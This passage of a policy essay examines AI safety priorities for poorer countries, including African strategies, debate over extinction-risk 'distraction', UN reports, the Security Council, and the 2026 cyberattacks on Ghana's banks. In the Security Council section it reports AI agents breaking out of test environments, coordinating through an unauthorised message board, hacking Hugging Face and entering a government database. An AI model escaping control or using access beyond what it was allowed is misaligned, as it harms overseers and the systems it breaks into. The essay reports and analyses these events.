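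That finding depends a good deal on how the study defined its categories. Its structural category combines the concentration of power with AI that escapes human control, and governments treat the two very differently. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, and both sound structural. Two months after the study, Lamola and Suminwa complained in New York about who makes the rules and who owns the technology. African governments do talk about concentrated power, at least when foreigners hold it, but they seldom mention AI escaping human control, the danger that people who put extinction first care about most.

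The study has other limits, several of which Iluobe and Selvan point out. Strategies are aspirational and often include more than a ministry can carry out. The speeches come only from occasions when AI was the main subject, so they cannot show how AI ranks beside health or debt. Language and translation difficulties kept some material out. The great majority of governments on the continent have no strategy, and those that have one are already the most engaged. Iluobe and Selvan infer that the rest probably neglect safety even more, which is plausible, but their material contains nothing from those countries. They also report no check on whether another reader would have given the same ratings. The depth rating hardly distinguishes between strategies, since all except Mauritania's are rated "substantive".

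### Whether safety can wait

One explanation for the pattern is that safety is a luxury that a government buys after it has paid for clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack electricity. They accept that a poor government may be setting its priorities rationally, but give two reasons why this explanation is incomplete.

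Their first reason is that many of the dangers are current. Disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already occur, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. The second is that the trade-off between safety and development is partly political. Large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent, and optimistic talk makes any safeguard look like an obstacle. The first reason is convincing about near-term harms. The second explains why a government might misjudge the trade-off, but the trade-off remains, because an official who spends the day assessing risks cannot spend it connecting schools to the internet.

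Their ratings allow a rough test of whether safety is a luxury. If it were, the richer countries in the sample should give it more attention. South Africa, the richest of the thirteen per head, rates only medium for its strategy. Rwanda and Ethiopia are among the poorest and rate medium-high, while Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire have much higher incomes and rate low. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter, and writing about safety costs far less than funding it. But these ratings don't suggest that governments simply become more careful as they get richer.

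The cost also depends on timing. A ministry that is buying customs software can require a manual backup in the contract for a modest sum. Adding one after the clerks have left and the supplier has the only copy of the data would cost much more. Iluobe and Selvan similarly argue that countries may find it hard to reverse early choices of infrastructure and standards. They don't consider the advantages of waiting, such as the chance to copy rules already tried elsewhere. Those advantages may be smaller for AI than for most technologies, since research they cite suggests that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

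For the most extreme risks, the luxury argument is stronger than Iluobe and Selvan allow. They acknowledge that no country can deal with structural risks alone. Benin could spend its entire budget on controlling superintelligent AI and make little difference, whereas a modest programme against mobile phone fraud would help people within a year. A government in that position might sensibly leave most of the research to others and join the kind of coalition Abungu and colleagues recommend.

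### An African agenda for safety

Segun and colleagues, most of them at African universities and research organisations, reject the idea that safety is somebody else's subject. They include Cecil Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, who have also argued that poorer countries should worry about highly capable AI, so worry about exclusion and worry about extreme risk can sit comfortably in the same person. They make five proposals:

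- Governments should base AI policy on human rights and start by protecting the people most vulnerable to harm.
- An African AI Safety Institute should test models developed on the continent, study risks there and evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, universities and campaigns should teach people how AI works and how to recognise what it fabricates.
- An early warning system should look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
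- The African Union should hold a forum on AI safety and security every year for at least ten years, publish an annual report and bargain jointly with technology companies.

Segun and colleagues use an index of responsible AI whose researchers found evidence of any work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covers. Only Kenya had all three of a government framework, government action and activity outside government. The researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, before South Africa published its draft framework, so the situation has probably improved somewhat. Many countries also have laws to build on, since 36 of the continent's 54 had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

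The proposed institute shows why access and safety are harder to separate than the speeches suggest. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of computing power, and Segun and colleagues say that its scarcity makes such tests difficult for African groups. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison in English but do so in Hausa, and nobody would find out unless Hausa speakers had both the model and the machines to test it thoroughly. Chips for that purpose would reduce risk outside Africa too, so a quota that withheld them in the name of safety would make people less safe.

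Their list of dangers is broad but gives little attention to extinction. They define AI safety to include existential risks, and one of their headings refers to "loss of control", but the text under it covers autonomous drones, private military contractors, and armed groups that might hijack military AI or use open models for propaganda. It does not mention rogue AI. The agenda also gives no costs and does not rank its five proposals in case the African Union can fund only one. The early warning system has the clearest case for saving lives soon, because false rumours contributed to attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in Congo, and AI makes such rumours easier to produce.

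### What governments say and what people fear

When a government asks for a say in global AI decisions, it does so on behalf of its citizens, but some of them fear it. Ugandan police have said that facial recognition cameras helped them track down more than 836 suspects. Ugandan activists objected to the cameras because of the state's human rights record, and activists in Zimbabwe fear that similar cameras in Bulawayo will be used to watch opponents. Segun and colleagues observe that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. The Ugandan statements that Iluobe and Selvan read are enthusiastic about AI and contain little about its risks, so anyone who took them to represent Ugandans' views would miss this fear.

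Public opinion may also differ from official policy in the other direction. The surveys of trust in AI that Abungu and colleagues cited cannot settle this, because people's trust in a product is little evidence of which disasters they most want to prevent. A clerk in Durban may find a chatbot helpful, expect to lose her job to it, and never have been asked about human extinction. A survey could show whether citizens share their governments' ranking only if it made them choose between slower access to AI, stronger protection from its misuse at home, and a lower chance of a global catastrophe.

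If other governments met Dar's demand for open and representative forums, every state would have a voice, but each would still decide whom it consulted. The African institute would face the same difficulty. Some existing safety institutes sit inside government departments, and others are independent. An institute that answered to a ministry might test American and Chinese chatbots thoroughly but not examine the police cameras.

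## Whether extinction risk has crowded out other harms

The four positions rest partly on values, but each also depends on testable claims. Critics of putting extinction first say that talking about it draws attention away from people AI already harms. The view that local breakdown and global catastrophe are one problem holds only if failures in weak states spread further than most have so far. A single institution for both kinds of risk would need a framework that covers both, and the UN's disaster framework is the obvious candidate. Governments that would support safety rules in return for access to AI will want to know whether rich countries have kept similar bargains.

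The claim about attention is the easiest to check, because officials publish their agendas and usually the names of invited speakers.

### The charge in 2023

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction by arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They suspected that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. Existing systems, they argued, by contrast already caused concentrated harm, were sure to worsen inequality, and could help governments and companies restrict people's freedom. Lazar and his co-authors also thought that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously was a more likely and much nearer danger than a rogue machine. They distrusted the company heads who had signed, because the rules these executives proposed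 would entrench their own power.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how one risk might displace another. A government passes only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders give money to the problems that society treats as priorities. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole field can end up focused on the same problem. They compared rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which could also kill everyone. Governments spend little on that risk because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

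Both groups made concessions. Lazar and his co-authors wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation, so long as they didn't dominate it. Richards and colleagues supported some research on them and accepted that talk of extinction might at least interest policymakers in AI safety. Richards's co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so the industry was not all on one side. The journal *Nature* was harsher. Its editors called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that the article *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

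These critics made several claims. One was that the public might worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. Another was that officials and funders might drop one subject for the other. Richards and colleagues also described a conflict between rules, which could arise even if attention were unlimited. A ban on publishing the most powerful models might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it could also make AI companies harder to inspect and protect the largest ones from competition.

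Even if interest in extinction and neglect of present harms rose together, one need not have caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates each step of the argument that extinction risk distracts from other harms. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from the harm AI does today. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract people from current harms.

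### What alarming headlines do to the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction risk makes the public less concerned about AI's other harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers.

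Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
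| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few would look true by chance without the correction.

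Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and it did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Study 1 is evidence against them, since people who read about extinction also came to see AI as more capable of immediate harm. In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

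Reading five alarming headlines did not make people in two rich countries care less about bias or lost jobs. This is good evidence against only the simplest form of the charge. The participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. The ratings in the table also let participants give every danger a high score, but officials cannot give every danger priority in a timetable or a budget. Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work.

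*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

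The experiments also differ from the dispute about poorer countries in the harms they cover. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the immediate harms discussed in the American and British debate, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. A cyberattack that shuts a poor country's only port is neither an extinction risk nor an everyday harm of that kind. The public could keep worrying about bias and misinformation, as the participants did, without ever having thought about such an attack.

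### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, and the first fits the critics' account best. Britain called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and the declaration that followed stressed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, naming misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it presented them as part of AI's broader effects.

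The emphasis then moved away from safety. After the Seoul summit in May 2024, France hosted an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names are weak evidence of what ministers discussed, but the forewords that two governments wrote for the safety report suggest a real difference. The British minister for AI titled his "Building a secure future for AI". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, titled his "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and wrote that for India and the "Global South" safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. If any topic received less attention at the summits between 2023 and early 2026, it was probably extreme risk.

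Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. By then, every summit will have been held in a rich or middle-income country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Most of them are poorer countries.

### The space in two scientific reports

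The summit at Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The UN panel published a preliminary report that July. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The table compares the space each report gives to four subjects. A section's length is the number of pages from its start to the start of the next section, according to the tables of contents. The total for the safety report covers the sections on particular risks, and the total for the panel's report covers all the sections of evidence and findings, including those on benefits.

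| Subject | Safety report (51 pages) | UN panel (30 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 pages | No section; shares 4 pages on AI agents and on security |
| Misuse | 26 pages on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons | No section; shares the same 4 pages, and 5 more on information, rights and democracy |
| Inequality | No section; 5 pages on jobs | 5 pages on concentrated power and unequal capacity, 1 on the economy |
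| Harm to poorer countries | No section | No section; short points in several places |

The count is crude because a section can cover more than its title suggests, and several of the panel's sections start or end in the middle of a page. Important subjects also don't always need many pages. But the differences are large enough that they would remain even with a good deal of error.

Even in a report about frontier AI, loss of control takes up only about a sixth of the pages on risks, while misuse takes up half. Most of the loss-of-control scenarios it covers fall well short of extinction. Lazar and his co-authors complained in 2023 that people were neglecting reckless or malicious users in favour of rogue machines. By page count, the report puts misuse ahead of loss of control, as they wanted.

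Critics could make more of what the second edition omits. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, which literally displaced bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright, all covered in the first edition. They say that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's. The panel did cover discrimination, privacy and the environment, but it is hard to say whether the same people will read about them there, since a minister may open only one of the two reports.

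The panel's report is broader. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains, from science and health to culture and child safety, and groups loss of control with cyberattacks, electricity use and electronic waste in one of them. It still warns that society lacks reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also describes a harm that has already occurred. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

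Neither report has much on disasters in poorer countries. The panel notes, in a list of problems caused by the concentration of AI, that these countries are "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because they have little local resilience. It adds, in one of the six main points of its security section, that they rely on foreign software. The panel identifies the right components, exposure and coping capacity, but does not describe how an attack would unfold or how many people it might hurt. Most of what it writes about poorer countries concerns what they lack, such as computing power, trained people and data in their own languages.

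If something is crowding out attention to disasters in fragile states, extinction risk is not the most likely cause. The safety report gives misuse more than three times as much space as loss of control, and the panel's report discusses access instead of vulnerability.

The choice of writers may help explain the lack of attention to how AI could cause a disaster in a poorer country. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries. The safety report had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but it lists no one at an African institution on its writing team. However, the 40-member panel did not produce a section on such a disaster despite its broader membership, so membership cannot be the whole explanation. There may also be little research to summarise, as the panel says that evidence on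 AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places.

### The Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The Dialogue was the first forum under a General Assembly mandate in which every government could discuss how to govern AI, so it is a fairer test of what governments want to talk about than an invitation-only summit.

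In their post, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns looked for common ground in the statements and found that the recurring theme was access to the technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it. They found no common ground on human rights or on peace and security. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most poorer countries, did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". On peace and security, the statements contained very little on where governments should deal with such dangers.

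Here the largest group of poorer countries left out the rights language people usually use to object to surveillance and discrimination, which is awkward for both sides of the 2023 argument. Critics had feared that concern about extinction would push aside present harms such as these, but that concern is very unlikely to explain the omission. A more plausible reason is that the group has well over a hundred members, some with poor records on rights, and needed wording that all of them would accept, such as the demand for access.

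Harm to children is one present harm that received attention at the UN. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on 8 September, and Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as a theme that stood out. The UN panel had given governments a reason to care by reporting an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 poorer countries into sexualised deepfakes. The victims are identifiable and hardly anyone opposes protecting children, which may matter more for an agenda than whether a risk lies in the present or the future.

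The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards a common understanding of priorities. The Center observes that a forum that includes everyone tends to settle on what nobody objects to. This tendency would favour the capacity fund over any ranking of catastrophes.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council, whose 15 members deal with threats to international peace, held its first meeting focused on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, on 23 September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation notes. This was more than three years after the statement that put extinction by AI beside nuclear war. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 under Britain's presidency and a second in December 2024 under that of the United States, according to Security Council Report's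 *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In a debate in September 2025, members worried mostly about military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* recounts.

France held the Council's presidency and invited four speakers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

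Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and the concentration of power. The last is close to what many poorer countries complain about. Amodei mentioned only misuse and loss of control as major risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

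None of the four came from a poorer country, and three of them run AI companies. Lazar and his co-authors had wanted more attention for the people who had long studied AI's harms to society and been largely overlooked, but the Council did not provide it on this occasion. The permanent members argued mainly about the pace of development and who should make the rules. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026), says that France wants development to keep step with people's ability to control the risks, the United States sees no reason to pause, and Russia would leave controls to each state. Pakistan's foreign minister, rather than any permanent member, raised the danger of exclusion.

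Recent events had also weakened the critics' argument from urgency. As the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Both incidents appear in the Center's account. By late 2026, systems that act against their developers' wishes were a present problem, though extinction remains hypothetical.

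Richards and colleagues might reply that their own warning signs have not appeared. They thought extinction by AI would deserve priority only after developments such as a fully automated economy or AI control over weapons of mass destruction, and hacking a website is far from either. But they also expected a superintelligent AI to depend on people and try to preserve them, and the agents' behaviour is a reason to be less sure that dependence produces obedience.

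### The call from Finland and Norway

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway and other signatories published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

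The published list contains leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Most of the countries are rich, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa also signed, as did the presidents of Moldova and Kazakhstan and Türkiye's foreign minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the original 20 countries was on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile and conflict-affected situations.

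The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The signatories describe systems that have evaded safeguards and gained access to real networks, which a government can take seriously without having a view on human extinction. They also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for "countries across all regions". These clauses commit the rich signatories to little, since they include no sum or deadline. They still suggest that a one-page text can address both control and access, and they may have made it easier for Ruto and Ramaphosa to sign. Iluobe and Selvan had already placed Kenya and South Africa among the African governments that speak most about regulating AI, so neither is typical of the continent.

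The call gives less attention to vulnerability. An evaluator in Nairobi could use the promised expertise to test a frontier model, but nothing in the call would help Kenya's hospitals keep working after an attack. The next step was even narrower. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, Finland and other governments joined researchers and AI companies in promising to check frontier models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong. Such warnings could help a poorer country that has the staff to act on them.

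### Money

Budgets would be better evidence than speeches, but there seem to be no reliable figures that separate spending on extinction risk from spending on other AI harms, partly because the spending is hard to categorise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helps to run the secretariat of the safety report, which has separate sections on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. The salaries of those staff could be counted under almost any of these categories.

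Even good figures could support opposite conclusions. Suppose a ministry spent $20 million on AI harms in 2022, all of it on fraud and biased decisions. In 2026 it spends $60 million, half on those problems and half on controlling frontier models. The share for fraud and bias has dropped to 50 percent, so a critic could say that frontier risk has crowded them out. But the amount has risen to $30 million, and a defender could say that alarm about frontier AI made the whole budget larger. Deciding between them would require knowing what the ministry would have spent if nobody had mentioned extinction.

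For a fragile state, the result might be the same whether or not extinction risk has crowded out other harms. A ministry in a rich country probably spends its money for both on laboratories, regulators and police at home. Either way, a port in a poorer country that had no backup system in 2022 would still have none in 2026.

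## How an AI-driven shock becomes a disaster in a weak state

At the end of November 2026, attackers targeted banks in Ghana in a milder version of the invented attack on customs software. Ghana was not on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile states, and the attacks did not become a disaster. They are still useful evidence because they show how a failure in banking software reached ordinary households and what limited the damage.

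### The attacks on Ghana's banks

By Friday 27 November, customers of Access Bank, GCB Bank, First Atlantic Bank and Fidelity Bank were having trouble with mobile banking, according to *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. At first, GCB and Stanbic Bank blamed system maintenance and Fidelity blamed a technical problem, according to Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals*. On Sunday the central bank, the Bank of Ghana, confirmed in its statement *Recent Cyber Attacks and Service Disruptions* that attackers had targeted several sectors of the economy, including finance.

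The central bank cut the daily limits on transactions from bank accounts and mobile money wallets. It also set limits for the first time for mobile money agents, the shopkeepers and kiosk owners who exchange cash for electronic money. Banks had to stay open longer for customers who needed to move larger sums. *Bank of Ghana orders immediate rollout of smart fraud monitoring tools* (Zurek, 2026) reports that the governor, Johnson Asiama, also ordered banks and payment companies to install tools that immediately block suspicious payments, and set up a 24-hour team for them to call.

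These limits slowed down honest customers as well as thieves. Agents said they were earning less, according to Ghanamma's *Cyberattacks* (2026). *Ghana Digital Banking Disruptions Threaten To Raise Business Costs* (Boadu, 2026) describes workers, traders and companies turning to cash machines, agents and branches just as wages and suppliers' bills fell due. *Ghana* (2026), a Radio France Internationale dispatch on allAfrica, quotes a father with bills to pay who got "a little something" on his fourth attempt in five days to withdraw cash.

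The central bank advised customers to fall back on cash machines, branches, agents and the text menus that work on basic phones. But many cash machines were empty, agents faced the new limits, and customers of the four banks had also reported problems with the text menus. A fallback that shares its software or its supply of banknotes with the main system may fail at the same time.

The two worst-affected channels carry instant transfers between banks and transfers between bank accounts and mobile wallets. They normally handle about GH¢91 billion ($7.7 billion) a month, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026). More than 90% of that moves between banks, in transfers that average about GH¢4,400 ($370). Transfers between accounts and wallets total only about GH¢6 billion, but customers make some 33 million of them a month,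 at an average of about GH¢190 ($16). Measuring the outage by the value of transfers would therefore give little weight to most of the payments it stopped.

Significant parts of the system were still offline on 2 December. *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline* (Mensah, 2026) reports that five days later an official of the Cyber Security Authority, which leads the investigation, said banks must assess their platforms thoroughly before fully restoring them. The official accepted that a long disruption could damage public confidence, but thought a hasty return would be worse. A bank with a clean duplicate of its system would not face that choice, because engineers could check one copy while customers used the other.

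The recorded harm is lost time, late payments and lost income. Early press coverage describes no deaths, hunger or riots. The central bank found no sign that attackers had compromised customers' deposits. In The New Statesman's *Six persons of interest arrested over Ghana banking cyberattacks* (2026), the communications minister says the attackers never got into the central bank or the company that settles payments between banks. Opposition politicians want Parliament to verify the findings independently. This is reasonable because nearly all the reassuring facts come from the institutions responsible for preventing the attack.

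### How firmly AI's role is known

Officials have blamed AI without publishing evidence. On 28 November, Asiama told a bankers' dinner that "agent swarm cyber-attacks" had intensified that week. An agent swarm is a group of AI programs that work on a task in parallel. Radio France Internationale took his words as confirmation that AI agents had carried out the attacks, but The New Statesman wrote on 1 December that the central bank had not confirmed that AI was used. Graphic Online's account of the bank's written statement mentions cyberattacks but not AI.

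Elhanan Owureku Asare, the central bank's head of fintech, was more explicit in a television interview on 3 December, reported in *‘We are fighting with that enemy that we don’t know’* (Serwaa, 2026). He said people were programming AI agents to find weaknesses in financial systems and steal money, and that some institutions had counted more than 200,000 attempted intrusions in a day. But he was describing a worldwide threat, and the figure counts attempts, not successful break-ins. Ordinary automated software can also produce huge numbers of attempts.

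Investigators provisionally think the attacks were coordinated. They had six "persons of interest" in custody by 3 December, but the task force was still finishing its report four days later. AI agents probably played a part, given what two senior officials have said, but criminals coordinated attacks on banks long before such agents existed. Banks and their supervisors also have some reason to prefer blaming AI agents, because customers may forgive a bank more readily for losing to a new technology than for leaving an old flaw unrepaired.

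The people queuing for cash suffered the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on whether the attackers relied on AI. If AI let a handful of people do what once took a large skilled team, safeguards on AI models could have prevented some of the harm. If the attackers used ordinary tools against neglected systems, AI safety research would have done little for Ghana, but better maintenance might have helped a lot.

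### Mobile money and exposure

Mobile money is an account attached to a phone number. A customer hands cash to an agent, who sends her the same amount in electronic money. She can then pay a shop, a school or a relative by phone, and the recipient can turn the money back into cash with another agent. Customers don't need a bank branch, so mobile money suits people whom banks have largely ignored. Ghana had 27.1 million active accounts in October 2026 and a population of about 35 million, although some people hold more than one account.

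Mobile money accounts help families cope with most disasters. After a flood, a daughter in Accra can send her parents money within minutes. But the accounts also increase exposure, because a family that once kept banknotes at home now depends on a phone network, a payment company, the bank that holds the company's deposits, and the link between them. If any of these fails, the family may be unable to spend its money, even though the money still exists.

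Agents can make up for this only briefly. Normally, some customers deposit cash and others withdraw it. In a scare, nearly everyone wants to withdraw, so an agent with GH¢5,000 has nothing left after 25 customers take GH¢200 each. The agent then has to get more cash from a bank, where the queue is already long.

A country's exposure depends on more than its wealth. A very poor country may have few digital payments to disrupt, but in Somalia, one of the world's weakest states, most adults use mobile money, mainly in US dollars. If the network failed, Somalia's central bank could not print dollars.

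Losses in Ghana were already rising before November. The Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,604 incidents and GH¢22.5 million in losses in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it recorded 4,938 incidents and GH¢209.7 million in losses, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). The average loss per incident rose almost ninefold, to about GH¢42,000 ($3,600). A few very large thefts could explain much of the increase, and the figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

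Another major attack could drive people back to cash, which Asiama also fears. The literature on accumulative risk describes this kind of slow loss of trust. People who use cash would be less exposed to the next attack, but they would lose a cheap and quick way to send money.

### Why some countries can defend themselves better

A software company can send a patch for a flaw to every customer on the same day, but some customers will take longer to install it. Many Ghanaian banks run modern apps on top of much older core systems, and The New Statesman says these older systems are hard to patch. Engineers have to check that a patch to the old system doesn't break anything that depends on it. A bank with a test copy of the system and its own specialists can run that check in days, while one that relies on a foreign contractor may have to wait for an appointment.

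Warnings alone do not close this gap. The Cyber Security Authority had issued several in the eight weeks before the attacks, in response to incidents elsewhere. It is not yet clear whether the affected banks ignored them, acted too slowly or faced a flaw that the warnings did not cover.

Staffing is another fixed cost that is harder for small institutions to cover. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one security desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A bank with 10 million customers can spread those salaries over far more accounts than a bank with 50,000. The attack in Ghana came over a weekend, when the fewest bank staff were on duty.

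The central bank plans to connect about 900 financial institutions to one shared security centre. If each institution staffed its own desk around the clock, they would need about 4,500 analysts in total, while a shared centre with 40 desks would need about 200. Sharing is probably the only way a poorer country can afford to protect its small banks, but a mistake at the centre could leave all 900 institutions without a warning.

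Access to defensive AI raises similar problems. Asiama ordered banks to install fraud-detection tools immediately, but such tools need good records, staff who can investigate alerts and a contract with a supplier. They can also block legitimate payments. Ghanaians make about 1.7 million payments a day through the two affected channels, so a tool that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would stop 1,700 a day. A tool trained on American spending habits might wrongly block more.

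The most capable AI models can help defenders find security flaws in software before criminals do. If a developer releases such a model first to large American companies, a bank in Accra has to wait, but a wider release would also help attackers. Pakistan's worry that a safety policy could become a policy of exclusion is more concrete in cybersecurity than in most other uses of AI. Still, the Ghanaian bank benefits from the American companies' early access if they repair software it also uses and it can install the repair.

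Money does not fully protect institutions from attack. Asare pointed out that attackers had hit well-resourced ones around the world. Rich and poor countries may differ less in whether an attack succeeds than in how quickly people can pay for food again.

### The same outage in two countries

An example with invented figures shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose an attack stops all electronic payments for seven days in two countries, each with 1.6 million households that normally pay by phone or card. In the better-prepared country, 5 percent of these households have only enough cash and food at home for one day, 15 percent have only enough for four days, and the rest can last the week. In the weaker country, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent.

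Shops in the better-prepared country can accept cards offline and collect the money later, which meets 70 percent of the need. Its central bank has enough spare banknotes and delivery vans to meet two-thirds of the rest. The weaker country has no offline payments, and its spare banknotes meet only a fifth of the need.

The table counts "household-days", meaning one household unable to pay for one day's food. For wages, it assumes that the share of employers short of money is the same as the share of households still short after help arrives, which is 10 percent in one country and 80 percent in the other.

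| | Better-prepared country | Weaker country |
|---|---|---|
| Household-days without money for food, before any help | 1.2 million | 5.28 million |
| Remaining after offline card payments | 360,000 | 5.28 million |
| Remaining after extra banknotes | 120,000 | 4.22 million |
| Households unable to buy food on the seventh day | 32,000 | 896,000 |
| Late monthly wages, out of 1 million due that week | 100,000 | 800,000 |
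| Days of casual work lost, among 300,000 labourers over five days | 150,000 | 1.2 million |

Both countries face the same hazard and exposure, but the weaker one has 35 times as many household-days without money for food. As in the pressure-and-release model, the difference comes from conditions that existed before the attack. Lower household savings multiply the harm by 4.4, the lack of offline payments by 3.3 and the shortage of banknotes by 2.4.

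Some of these families would avoid hunger because shopkeepers give credit to people they know and neighbours share food. But a shopkeeper who cannot pay the wholesaler will soon have little to sell. Late wages arrive eventually, though a family may have borrowed at a high rate in the meantime. Casual labourers who found no work that week never recover the lost pay.

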